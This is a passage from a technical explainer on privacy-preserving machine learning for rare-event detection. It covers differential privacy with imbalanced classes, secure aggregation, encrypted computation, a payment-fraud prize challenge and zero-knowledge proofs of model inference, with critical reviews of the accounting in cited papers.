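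SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates new rare records at random points between an existing rare record and one of its k nearest rare neighbours. A record can be a near neighbour of many others, so removing it can change many of the new records. The bound on the overall ε grows exponentially with the number of features. With 25 features, k = 5 and one new record per rare record, Rosenblatt and colleagues report that training with ε = 1 gives an overall ε of 213, and that an overall ε of 1 would require training with ε = 0.0047. The figure of 213 seems too low, because it relies on a version of their theorem whose δ exceeds 1 at these settings. Their version without δ gives about 1,100.

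SMOTE also leaks in practice. It places new records on straight lines between real ones, so the lines cross exactly at real records. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (Ganev, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses this to reconstruct the real rare records from the synthetic records alone. The attack recovered 85% of them on average over eight datasets, with no false reconstructions, and all of them when the common class was at least 20 times larger. It needs the synthetic data, so it doesn't apply to a bank that releases only a classifier. But membership inference was also more successful against classifiers trained on SMOTE-augmented data.

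Bagging, which trains many models on random subsets and takes a vote, fails for a different reason. Some researchers had argued that the random sampling makes it private without added noise. Rosenblatt and colleagues proved that, for a dataset of n records, if δ is smaller than 1/n then ε is at most 1/n, which is too small for the model to learn anything. Training each model privately fixes the guarantee but splits the privacy budget among the models.

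The builder can keep class weights private by multiplying each record's loss by its weight before clipping, so that no record's contribution exceeds the clipping norm. Weights based on exact class counts would break the privacy guarantee, because one more fraud would change the weight of every record. The bank can instead use a published fraud rate or a noisy count of its own frauds. But weights may achieve little in DP-SGD, because clipping can cancel their effect. With a clipping norm of 1, a fraud's gradient of length 20 is clipped to length 1 whether or not the fraud is given extra weight.

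Private synthetic data is the other workable remedy. The builder fits a model of the whole dataset under DP, draws equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate records from it, and trains an ordinary classifier on them. Because post-processing preserves the DP guarantee, the bank can then try a thousand settings without using more of the privacy budget. It can also set the threshold on synthetic records, provided it draws them at the real base rate of fraud.

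Rosenblatt and colleagues compared four private methods on eight datasets of 336 to 11,183 records, in which the common class was 8.6 to 130 times as large as the rare class. They used ten seeds and five values of ε from 0.05 to 5, and did not tune the private models. The table gives average ranks from 1 (best) to 4.

| Method | AUROC | F1 | Recall | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
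| Synthetic data, then boosted decision trees | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.26 | 1.45 |
| Logistic regression | 2.77 | 2.62 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| Logistic regression with class weights | 3.19 | 2.65 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| Neural network with class weights | 2.89 | 3.58 | 3.70 | 3.37 |

Synthetic data ranked first on every metric except recall, where the top three methods were nearly equal. Ranks don't show how large the gaps were, and some datasets had only about 30 rare records, too few for any method to do well at low ε. The synthetic method is also limited to data with few features, and generating the data took more than 50 hours of compute. With many features, weighted logistic regression is the sensible fallback.

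### Class-aware noise and personal privacy levels

Later work has changed the noise itself. In *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection*, Sana (2026) trained a network to recognise falls from wearable sensors and added less noise to batches that contained more falls.

| Dataset | F1 without DP | F1 with uniform noise | F1 with class-aware noise | Reported ε, class-aware |
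|---|---|---|---|---|
| SisFall | 0.933 | 0.837 | 0.870 | 35.1 |
| UP-Fall | 0.808 | 0.735 | 0.820 | 26.7 |
| MobiAct | 0.861 | 0.756 | 0.831 | 12.2 |

These values of ε already give weak privacy, and the real ones are far higher. Sana clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient, so one record can change the update by more than the clipping norm. The noise level also depends on the private labels in the batch. The accounting uses the largest noise level, which Sana calls conservative, but this understates the leakage because smaller noise leaks more. The noise multiplier on SisFall was 0.02, so even with correct clipping, one record could shift an update by 50 standard deviations of the noise, and a single such update has an ε above 1,000. The guarantee also protects only a short window of sensor data, which overlaps its neighbours, rather than a person. The gains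 may simply come from adding less noise.

*INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that arises when people can choose their own ε. Patients with a stigmatised disease will probably choose a strict one. The training algorithm then samples their records less often or clips them harder, and the model becomes worse at recognising the disease.

Their remedy sorts each batch by loss and gives progressively smaller weights to the records with the lowest losses. Suppose the three lowest-loss records have weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, starting from the lowest, and all the others have weight 1. If a new record joins in second-lowest place, it gets 0.5, and the records that had 0.5 and 0.75 move up to 0.75 and 1. The weights change by 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, so the sum of gradients moves by at most one clipping norm. The sorting needs no extra noise, and the proof covers it.

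On image datasets, accuracy rose by about 10 points for the owners with the strictest privacy, and overall accuracy was unchanged or slightly better. Some owners with looser privacy lost a little accuracy. Each owner held different classes, an extreme case that makes the problem worse than it is in most real data.

Giving more weight to high-loss records should help a fraud classifier, but it would harm an autoencoder trained on contaminated data, because hidden frauds have the highest losses. Tian and colleagues note that their analysis also works with other sorting orders, so a bank could reverse the order and give records gradually less weight as their loss rises. This would avoid the doubled noise that a sharp percentile cut-off requires.

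### Privately generated attacks

In *Privacy-Aware Generative Augmentation for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Using Differential Privacy*, Ha, Dang and Dinh (2026) trained two kinds of generator with DP-SGD to produce extra attack records for CICIDS2017. One was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator is trained against a second network that learns to tell its output from real data. The other was a variational autoencoder. They tested ε from 0.5 to 8, with noise multipliers from 10.0 down to 1.1, and trained two ordinary classifiers on the results.

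With the GAN's records, macro-F1 stayed between 0.969 and 0.981 for both classifiers. With the autoencoder's records, a random forest performed equally well, but boosted trees reached only 0.78 to 0.81. At the highest level of augmentation, the boosted trees caught 16% of password-guessing attacks and no infiltration attacks at any ε.

The privacy accounting looks sound but covers only the generators. The classifiers were trained on real records as well as generated ones, so releasing a classifier has no DP guarantee. The real records may also explain why recall hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 8. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare classifiers trained only on real or only on synthetic data. The rare-class figures are also coarse. An infiltration recall of 0.857 is what detecting 6 of 7 cases would give.

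### Auditing a federated intrusion detector

A useful check on any of these methods is to list every step that uses real records and ask whether ε covers it. In *FedSMOTE-DP*, Alsolami and Ilyas (2026) trained an intrusion detector for medical devices across eight simulated clients, applying SMOTE either at each client or to the pooled data. With SMOTE at each client, they report 94.6% accuracy at ε = 3 versus 93.2% without noise, and suggest that the noise reduced overfitting. Each test had only 1,000 records, so the gap is 14 records, which chance could easily explain in single runs.

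| Step that uses real records | Does the stated ε cover it? |
|---|---|
| Normalising the features | Only if ε protects whole clients |
| SMOTE at each client | Only if ε protects whole clients |
| SMOTE on the pooled data | No |
| Training updates, clipped to length 1.5 | Yes, if the noise is large enough |
| Stopping when validation accuracy stalls | No |

The method clips each client's whole update, which suits a client-level privacy guarantee. Such a guarantee would cover everything a client does to its own data, including SMOTE. Pooled SMOTE would still break it, because records built from one hospital's data end up at other hospitals.

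The noise was probably too small for that guarantee. If all eight clients take part in 30 rounds, ε = 3 requires a noise multiplier of about 7.6. In a network with roughly 11,000 parameters, each round's noise vector would be about 100 times as long as the largest possible sum of the updates. The heartbeat autoencoder learned almost nothing at a similar ratio, so an accuracy of 94.5% with that much noise is hard to believe. If the noise was instead calculated by assuming that each record appears in only a small share of the batches, the guarantee would apply to single records. That would require clipping each record's gradient, which the method doesn't do, and the guarantee wouldn't cover SMOTE.

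Alsolami and Ilyas also give conflicting settings, so readers can't recompute the guarantee from their description. They mention both eight clients and three, and their values of ε include 0.5, 0.8, 1, 3, 5 and 10.

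## Secure aggregation and encrypted computation compared with noise

In the federated intrusion detector that Alsolami and Ilyas tested, each client trained on its own records and a server combined the results. In such a system, the server may learn about a client's records from what the client sends, and anyone who uses the finished detector may learn about the records it was trained on. Encryption and noise can't replace each other because encryption provides input privacy, which means that those who compute together don't see one another's data, while noise provides output privacy, which means that the published result doesn't reveal individual records.

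### Learning without collecting the records

Federated learning trains a shared model while the records stay where they are. In each round, a server sends the current model to the data holders. Each holder trains it on its own records and returns the changes to the parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates to produce the model for the next round.

An update can still reveal private information. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word, where one phone's update can sometimes reveal individual words its owner typed. The server needs only the average of the updates to improve the model. Secure aggregation is a protocol that gives the server only their sum.

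### Masks that cancel

Suppose banks A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one bank adds to its value and the other subtracts. A and B share the mask 3, A and C share 4, and B and C share −2.

| Bank | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +3 + 4 | 12 |
| B | 7 | −3 − 2 | 2 |
| C | 9 | −4 + 2 | 7 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

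The server receives 12, 2 and 7. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is still 21.

Masks as small as these would reveal roughly how large each value is. Real protocols therefore draw each mask at random from 0 to R − 1, where R is larger than any possible sum, and keep only the remainder after dividing the masked value by R. That remainder is equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the true value, so it reveals nothing by itself.

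A model with a million parameters needs a million masks for every pair of banks. Instead of sending them all, each pair can use a generator to expand one shared secret number into the masks. To get that number, each bank publishes one key and keeps another secret. Any two banks can derive the same number from their own secret key and the other's public key, but the server that passes the public keys along can't.

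### When a party drops out

If bank C loses its connection after the banks have agreed on the masks, the server receives only the masked values 12 and 2 from A and B. These sum to 14, but the true values, 5 and 7, sum to 12. The extra 2 comes from the masks that C's value would have cancelled.

Bonawitz and colleagues use secret sharing to handle parties that drop out. Before anyone sends a masked value, each party splits its secret key into pieces and gives one to every other party. A set number of pieces is enough to rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. If a party drops out, the server collects enough pieces from the others to rebuild that party's masks and remove them from the sum.

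This repair creates a new risk, which *FederBoost* (2020) describes. A dishonest server could receive C's masked 7, pretend that C had dropped out, and ask the others for C's key. It could then remove the masks and read C's true value of 9. To prevent this, each party adds a second mask and splits that into pieces too. The server then needs both C's key and C's second mask to read C's value, and the others will hand over pieces of one or the other, but never both.

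Dropouts are common when the parties are phones. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) gives typical rates of 6% to 10%. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol can tolerate a third of the devices dropping out midway. Banks and hospitals are more reliable, and *FederBoost* assumes that large organisations won't drop out, so it uses a much simpler version of the protocol.

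### What it costs

With 1,024 users, about a million parameters and 16-bit values, the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues sends 1.73 times as much data as sending the updates unmasked would. With 16,384 users and 17 million parameters, the factor is 1.98. Most of the extra traffic comes from the additional bits each value needs so that the sum will fit. Adding 1,024 16-bit numbers can produce a 26-bit number, so every masked value needs 26 bits, 1.63 times as many as the original.

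Each user's work grows in proportion to the number of parties, which limits the size of the group. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* makes this work grow much more slowly. Zhu, Wan and Caire (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, prove the minimum communication and randomness that a secure aggregation protocol needs, and give a scheme that adapts to the actual dropouts instead of always being designed for the worst case.

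Secure aggregation reduces accuracy very little. Its masks work only on whole numbers, so each party has to round its update, but a 16-bit number represents any entry between −1 and 1 to within 0.000015. A fraud detector trained this way should catch the same frauds as one trained on openly shared updates, including the rare ones that noise would hide.

### What the exact sum gives away

The same precision is a privacy risk for the people behind rare records. Suppose 100 companies use secure aggregation to count logins from a country where none of them has staff. If the sum is 1, the server's operator learns that one such login took place. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that when someone types a rare word on a keyboard, the operator can learn that somebody in the group typed it, but not who. For some records, such as a patient's unusual heartbeat, knowing that the record exists may be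 enough to identify the person.

Model updates behave the same way. If one payment changes the model in a direction that no other payment affects, the sum in that direction comes entirely from that payment, even if a thousand more banks contribute updates.

Small groups give even less protection. In the example with three banks, A and B could pool their values and subtract 5 and 7 from 21 to get C's 9. The server can also compare sums. If it collects the same weekly count from 100 banks and then from 99 of them, the difference is the missing bank's count.

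The trained model also leaks information about its training data. Secure aggregation produces the same model as federated learning without it, apart from rounding, so membership inference against that model works equally well. An exact sum has an infinite ε, however strong the encryption. If the makers of a heartbeat detector had combined updates under secure aggregation, an attacker who saw the detector's reconstruction errors would have been just as successful.

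### Sharing the noise

Secure aggregation becomes much more useful when the parties also add noise, because they can split the noise between them. Suppose 100 banks want to count payments that match a new fraud pattern, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for each payment. The exact condition for Gaussian noise requires a standard deviation of about 3.7.

If the server sees the count from each of the 100 banks, every bank has to add the full noise, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The variances add, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 3.7 × √100 = 37. If the server sees only the sum, each bank can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.37, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 0.37 × √100 = 3.7.

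| Who adds the noise | Noise per bank | Noise in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank, with counts sent openly | 3.7 | 37 |
| Each bank, under secure aggregation | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| A trusted collector, once | 0 | 3.7 |

If the banks together have 60 matching payments, the pattern would be hard to distinguish from noise in the first row and obvious in the other two. Secure aggregation gives the banks the accuracy of a trusted collector without requiring them to trust one. The noise in the first row is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of parties, which would be 100 for 10,000 phones.

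Each bank's protection now depends on the encryption. If the masks failed and the server saw a single bank's count with noise of 0.37, ε for a payment in that count would be about 14. If 10 of the 100 banks drop out, their noise is missing and ε rises to about 1.06. Banks that secretly help the server have the same effect because they can reveal their noise. The banks can allow for this by sizing their noise for the smallest number of honest banks they expect to take part. If they plan for 67, each adds noise of 0.46, and the total noise is 4.6 when all 100 take part.

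The saving also applies only to numbers that the parties add up. In the heartbeat study by Akyol and colleagues, the largest hospital took about 160 noisy training steps between exchanges with the server. To share that noise, the hospitals would have had to add up their gradients at every step, in about 8,000 exchanges instead of 50. They could instead clip and add noise to each hospital's whole update, but this makes the hospital the unit of privacy, and ten hospitals are too few to hide any one hospital's contribution.

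In *AnoFel* (Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi, 2025), a small committee adds the noise. Users send encrypted updates, the committee sums them without decrypting them, and each member adds some encrypted noise before the committee decrypts the total. The amount of noise is therefore right however many users take part in a round. AnoFel also hides who took part, which can be sensitive in a study of people with a particular disease. With 512 users, the older protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues was 1.3 to 2 times faster, but it adds no noise and doesn't hide participation.

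Encryption removes the need for the extra noise that participants add when they work separately, but they still need noise to keep the output private. In *AnoFel*'s tests, that noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.22% on handwritten digits, by 0.8% to 3.7% on small photographs in ten categories, and by 8% to 12% on a harder image task.

### Computing on hidden data

Secure aggregation can only add. Two more general methods can run almost any calculation on hidden data.

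Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. It can combine an encrypted 5 and an encrypted 7 into an encrypted 12 without being able to read any of them. Some schemes support only one operation, such as addition, while fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication and so can compute anything. Ramirez and Sebastian-Cardenas (2024), in *A Computational Review of Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms for the Smart Grid*, identify the amount of computation required as the main drawback of homomorphic encryption. Long calculations are especially slow because the computer has to refresh the encrypted numbers during the calculation, a step called bootstrapping.

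Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several computers, none of which sees the data. Suppose a bank splits the value 40 into 17, −60 and 83 and sends one piece to each of three computers. A second bank splits 25 into 50, 12 and −37. Each computer adds its two pieces, and the results, 67, −48 and 46, sum to 65. As with masks, real systems draw the pieces from a large range and work with remainders, so one piece reveals nothing. The computers can add without exchanging messages, but they must exchange them to multiply or compare. A decision tree makes a comparison at every branch, so it needs many messages.

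*Making Federated Analytics With Strong Privacy Practical* (Liu, 2024) also considers trusted hardware, a processor whose owner can't read what it computes. It is fast and exact, but everyone has to trust its design and manufacturer. Cryptography is also exact but can need too many computing resources to be practical, especially if some parties might break the protocol's rules.

| Method | What it hides | What stays visible | Main cost |
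|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each party's value, from the server | The exact sum | Up to twice the traffic |
| Homomorphic encryption | The data, from the computer that processes them | The exact result, for whoever holds the key | Computing time |
| Multi-party computation | The data, from each computer | The exact result | Messages between the computers |
| Trusted hardware | The data, from the machine's owner | The exact result | Trust in the manufacturer |
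| Differential privacy | Each record, from those who see the result | A noisy result | Accuracy |

### A test on payment fraud

The US and UK governments ran a prize challenge, ending in 2023, that required both kinds of privacy. SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks, supplied artificial data that resembled its own. SWIFT has records of which payments took place and which were anomalous, but little information about the customers. The banks have their customers' names and addresses and flag suspicious accounts, but each sees only its own payments.

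*Privacy-Preserving Membership Queries for Federated Anomaly Detection* (Vos, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) describes a finalist's system in which the payment network trains a classifier under DP on its own payments, and an encrypted check with the banks improves each score. The classifier's only two features were whether the payment involved two currencies and how long it took to settle. The training data held about 3 million ordinary payments and 3,521 anomalous ones. The test data held about 1 million ordinary payments and 1,279 anomalous ones, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.001. The table gives the average AUPRC over five runs.

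| Model | No DP | ε = 5 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.963 | 0.669 | 0.645 | 0.648 |
| Random forest with the bank check | 0.979 | 0.743 | 0.727 | 0.716 |
| Logistic regression | 0.943 | 0.915 | 0.908 | 0.869 |
| Logistic regression with the bank check | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.925 | 0.892 |

The forest performed better than the other model without DP but far worse with it. Noise isn't the main reason, since the forest had already lost 0.294 at ε = 5, the weakest privacy setting, and lost only another 0.021 as ε fell to 0.5.

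Most of the loss comes from how the private algorithm builds its trees. An ordinary forest compares many thresholds for the settlement time and keeps those that best separate anomalies from normal payments. Each comparison uses the data, so under DP it would use some of the privacy budget. The private algorithm instead picks its features and thresholds at random and saves the budget for other steps. This works when almost any threshold helps, but settlement time helped only with well-chosen thresholds. If the anomalies fell in a window that covered 1% of the range, a random threshold would land inside it once in a hundred tries.

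For the logistic regression, Vos and colleagues first sorted settlement times into bins. They used a fifth of the privacy budget to choose the bin edges and the rest to train the model with DP-SGD. Their results don't include a private forest trained on the same bins, so some of the regression's advantage may come from the bins rather than the model. Comparing private versions of several models is still worthwhile, because the ranking without noise can be badly misleading.

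The stated ε does not account for feature selection. Vos and colleagues chose both features after seeing which ones revealed anomalies in the labelled payments. This is harmless with artificial data, but it would weaken the privacy guarantee for real payments.

### The encrypted check with the banks

The check compares the names, addresses and account numbers in a payment with the banks' own records. It works as follows:

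1. Each bank builds an encrypted table of its accounts once, leaving out any that it has flagged, and sends it to the network. Looking up a listed account gives an encrypted zero, and looking up anything else gives an encrypted random value. The network can't tell the two apart.
2. For each payment, the network looks up the sender in one bank's table and the receiver in the other's, and adds the two encrypted results.
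3. The network and both banks multiply the encrypted sum by secret random numbers. A zero stays zero, and anything else becomes meaningless.
4. The three decrypt the result together, in such a way that only the network sees it.

A zero means that both accounts match and neither is flagged. Any other result gives the payment the highest possible anomaly score, whatever the model's own score was.

The check alone had an AUPRC of only 0.294, but it improved every model. It added about 0.02 for the logistic regression and 0.07 to 0.08 for the private forests, which had more room to improve.

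Training and checking together took 27 minutes with two banks and 45 minutes with nine on a desktop computer. A bank with 250,000 accounts needed about 90 seconds to build its table and must rebuild it only when its records change. In a test with tables of about 262,000 accounts, one check took 8.3 seconds including setup, and 512 checks sent together took 11 seconds. Each extra check therefore took about 5 milliseconds, and at that rate a million payments would take about an hour and a half on one processor thread.

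The design reduces traffic more than running time. After the setup, a bank sent 160 bytes for one check, compared with 3.84 gigabytes under a standard protocol for comparing private lists. Vos and colleagues also measured a large difference in running time, but they acknowledge that the paper introducing the standard protocol reported much faster times, similar to those of their own design.

### The one bit it reveals

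The check reveals one bit per payment to the network, and the model's ε does not cover it. A zero means that the name, address and account number are all correct. A nonzero result is harder to interpret, but the network can learn more by comparing payments. If two payments name the same customer and only one fails the check, the mismatch must be in another detail. If a payment passes in March and an identical one fails in April, one of the banks has probably flagged an account or changed its details. That could expose a customer who is under suspicion but innocent.

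Vos and colleagues argue that some of this leakage is unavoidable. If anomalies usually come with mismatched records, learning that a payment is anomalous already suggests a mismatch. They also note that a network with unlimited queries could eventually learn a bank's whole dataset, and suggest that banks count the queries. In an extended version, the check stays encrypted until the system has combined it with the model's decision, so the network learns only whether to raise an alert. However, the network loses the graded score for ranking alerts.

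The banks could also randomise their answers under local DP. Vos and colleagues expect this to fail because anomalies are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber real ones. They are right at any strict ε, as the example of a million devices using randomised response showed.

### Other entries and later work

*Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint winner of the challenge that used very little local noise. Banks randomise each account's flag at ε = 10 and send it to an outside collector, which identifies payments only by random numbers. At that ε, randomised response flips about one flag in 22,000, or about 23 flags among the 500,000 accounts in the test. The collector therefore sees nearly every flag unchanged, and customers' privacy depends on the collector and the network not sharing what they know.

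The network and the collector then train decision trees together on encrypted gradients. Encryption makes training slower but doesn't reduce accuracy, because the calculation is the same as on unencrypted data. Ten trees took 1.1 hours to train, with an AUPRC of 0.47 at a depth of three and 0.65 at a depth of five. Abadi, Doyle and colleagues compare Starlit with a baseline, but the baseline appears to be Starlit itself with the shallower trees, so the comparison doesn't measure what is lost by protecting privacy.

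These scores are well below the 0.935 that Vos and colleagues reached with DP at ε = 5. But Abadi, Doyle and colleagues say they made no effort to find good features, while Vos and colleagues found that settlement time was a crucial feature. In this challenge, the choice of features probably affected detection more than the choice of privacy technology.

The two teams also disagree about what Starlit reveals. Vos and colleagues write that the network learns whether each of its records matches each bank's data. According to Starlit's security definition, the network learns only the sizes of the banks' datasets and whatever the training leaks, while each bank learns which of its customers appear in the network's data. Anyone who wants to use Starlit should settle this first.

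Other entries made different compromises:

- Hafiz Asif and three colleagues had the banks encode their records in compact, unencrypted tables. Vos and colleagues object that these tables leak information about the customers in them.
- *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (2023) encrypts data against outsiders, but the network decrypts the banks' data and trains on it, according to Vos and colleagues.
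- A system by Qiu and colleagues uses masks that cancel, but has no way to recover if a bank drops out. According to Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, a single missing message is enough to spoil the training.
- A system by Kadhe and colleagues relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which Abadi, Doyle and colleagues consider too slow to scale well.

*Privacy-Preserving Graph-Based Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) applies fully homomorphic encryption, the slowest of these tools, to models of the links between accounts. In *HybridFL*, Khan, ten Thij and colleagues (2026) train one model across a payment network and several banks, and emphasise that the raw data stay where they are. Keeping raw data in place is a weaker guarantee than input or output privacy, because model updates and finished models can both reveal records.

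### Why one leakage score doesn't work

Some studies rank noise and encryption on a single scale. For example, Vasanthi, Darshne and colleagues (2026), in *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI*, trained a classifier across five simulated hospitals and compared four settings.

| Setting | Leakage score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.0 | 95.9% |
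| Secure aggregation | 0.6 | 94.0% |
| Differential privacy | 0.4 | 92.9% |
| Both | 0.2 | 93.0% |

The leakage scores are fixed numbers in the description of the program, not measurements. Vasanthi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no reconstruction attacks and mean the scores only as a relative ranking. The paper gives no value for ε, but it gives a noise multiplier of 0.5. If each hospital added that much noise to its clipped update in all eight rounds, ε would be about 40 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is practically no protection. A separate part of the program sets leakage to one divided by the privacy budget ε, so a larger ε would count as less leakage, when in fact it allows more.

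The accuracy column also shows a drop of two percentage points with secure aggregation, which should change nothing except rounding. The drop amounts to 22 of the 1,143 test images, and Vasanthi and colleagues trained each setting only once, so it may well be chance.

Better measurements wouldn't rescue the scale, because the ranking depends on who is looking.

| Who is looking | Secure aggregation only | Noise added by the server only | Shared noise under secure aggregation |
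|---|---|---|---|
| A server that receives the updates | Sees the exact sum | Sees every update | Sees a noisy sum |
| Someone who has the finished model | Sees the exact model | Sees a noisy model | Sees a noisy model |

Secure aggregation protects against a curious server but not against a customer who has the finished detector, and the reverse is true of noise added by that server. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi compare protocols in a table with separate columns for privacy during the computation and privacy of the output. They list the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues as having the first but not the second.

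*A Comparative Study of Privacy-Preserving Techniques in Federated Learning* has a related problem. It tests malware detectors that use homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation or noisy voting among several models against the same four attacks, and reports that every combination beat plain federated learning on all four. One of the attacks is poisoning, in which a participant trains on bad data or sends a harmful update. Encryption can't stop poisoning, because the harmful update is still added to the sum. It can even make poisoning harder to detect, since a server that sees only the sum can't inspect individual updates or check that participants clipped them.

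## Zero-knowledge proofs compared with noise

A server that sees only the sum of its participants' updates can't tell whether each participant followed the rules. Zero-knowledge proofs can let it check, because they convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A proof leaves an answer exact and shows that someone computed it correctly from hidden data, whereas noise makes the answer less exact so that it discloses little about any one record.

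Suppose a payment network and its member banks agree on a fraud detector, and the network immediately settles any payment that scores below the detector's threshold. One bank doesn't want to show the network its customer's details. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank (the prover) can convince the network (the verifier) that the payment scores below the threshold without showing the payment.

### How the bank proves a score

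The bank starts by committing to the payment, which means publishing a number that fixes the payment's details without revealing them. As Nguyen and Thai explain in *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (2022), a commitment has to be hiding, so that nobody can work out the contents, and binding, so that the bank can't later claim different contents. They use the Pedersen commitment

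C(m, r) = g^m · h^r,

where m is the hidden value, r is a random number that the bank keeps secret, and g and h are public. Without r, every possible m fits the commitment equally well.

Next, the two sides write the detector as a circuit, a list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime and results that reach p wrap round to 0. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + 7x₂ and a score of 100 or more raises an alert. A payment with x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 4 scores 64. A circuit has no operation for comparing numbers, so the bank shows that 99 − 64 = 35 is not negative by writing it in seven binary digits (32 + 2 + 1). The circuit checks that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 do, and that the digits, multiplied by their place values, add up to 35. For a payment that scored 120, the difference would be −21, which wraps round to p − 21 and is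 far too large for seven digits.

Wrapping can also help someone cheat. If p were 101, a score of 120 would become 19 and pass. The circuit must therefore limit the size of every input and intermediate result. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2³¹ because small numbers are fast to process, and proves for every step that no value can wrap.

Neural networks need many multiplications, and some operations that circuits lack, such as division and square roots. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes several shortcuts. For division, the prover supplies the quotient and remainder, and the circuit only checks them. For a square root x of y, the circuit checks that x² ≤ y ≤ (x + 1)². To check a matrix product AB = C, the circuit compares A(Bv) with Cv for a random vector v. With 100-by-100 matrices this takes 30,000 multiplications instead of a million, and a wrong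 C almost never passes.

The bank then builds the proof. Many systems for neural networks use the sumcheck protocol, which lets the verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the bank claims that the hidden numbers 5, 7, 9 and 2 add up to 23:

1. The bank arranges them in two rows, (5, 7) and (9, 2), with totals of 12 and 11. It sends the straight line through those totals, q(z) = 12 − z.
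2. The network checks that q(0) + q(1) = 23 and picks a random z, say 4, where the line has the value 8.
3. Continuing each column along its own straight line to z = 4 gives the numbers 21 and −13. The bank now has to prove that these add up to 8, which is the same task with half as many numbers.
4. After the last round one number remains, and the network checks it against the commitment.

If the bank claimed a total of 30, it would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the check at a random z would almost certainly fail. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In practice the bank also masks its messages with random values, so that the row totals reveal nothing, and it computes each z from a hash of everything sent so far. The proof is then a single file that the network can check later without further messages.

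To verify a payment, the network needs only the commitment, the detector and the proof. It should also require the settlement to use the same commitment. Otherwise, the bank could generate the proof for a harmless payment and then send a different one.

### What the proof leaves exposed

Noise works badly for scoring a single payment, because differential privacy limits how differently a detector can treat a fraudulent payment and a legitimate one. A zero-knowledge proof has no such limit and doesn't reduce accuracy, because it doesn't hide the detector's output.

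The network therefore learns that the payment scored below the threshold. If the bank sends no proof, the network can guess that the payment scored above it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that systems that prove a rounded copy of a model sometimes fail for an honest provider because the copy and the real model disagree. Whether a proof appears then depends on hidden values, and someone who sends enough queries can learn about those values from the failures.

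A proof also does not protect the people whose payments trained the detector. The network can still run membership inference on the detector, so protecting those people requires DP in training.

A correct computation also does not make its inputs true. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes that US banks prove to examiners that a committed model meets supervisory requirements on committed validation data, without revealing the model or the data. The rules it addresses cover fraud and money-laundering detectors. A bank could prove a recall of 80% this way, but if it chose easy validation cases, the figure would be misleading even though the proof was valid.

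### Rounding

Circuits work on whole numbers, so the builder has to round the detector's parameters and scores. Rounding can change a decision only when the score is near the threshold. If rounding moves a score by at most 0.01, and 20 payments in a million have scores that close to the threshold, at most 20 decisions in a million change.

Rounding affects large models more because the errors pass through many layers. Solberg's whole-number version of a language model with 32 billion parameters agreed with the original on the most likely next word or word fragment at only 86.3% of positions. But two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard knowledge and arithmetic tests, so many of these changes may be harmless. A bank can avoid disputes by using the rounded detector everywhere and measuring its recall.

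### How long proofs take

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) splits a model into parts, commits to the values passed between them, and proves the parts in parallel. For GPT-2, a small language model, this cut proving time from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds. Running the model on the same machine took 0.095 seconds, so the proof took about 320 times as long. The table also includes a test from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) of an older system, zkLLM, and Solberg's figures for Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve.

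| System and model | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkComposer, VGG16 image network | 20.6 s | 1.0 MB | about 1 ms | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| zkComposer, GPT-2, 64 tokens | 30.6 s | 0.27 MB | 0.27 s | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| zkLLM, Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 0.18 MB | 2.4 s | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
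| Sable, Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | Solberg |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | about 9 s each in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | not given | Solberg |

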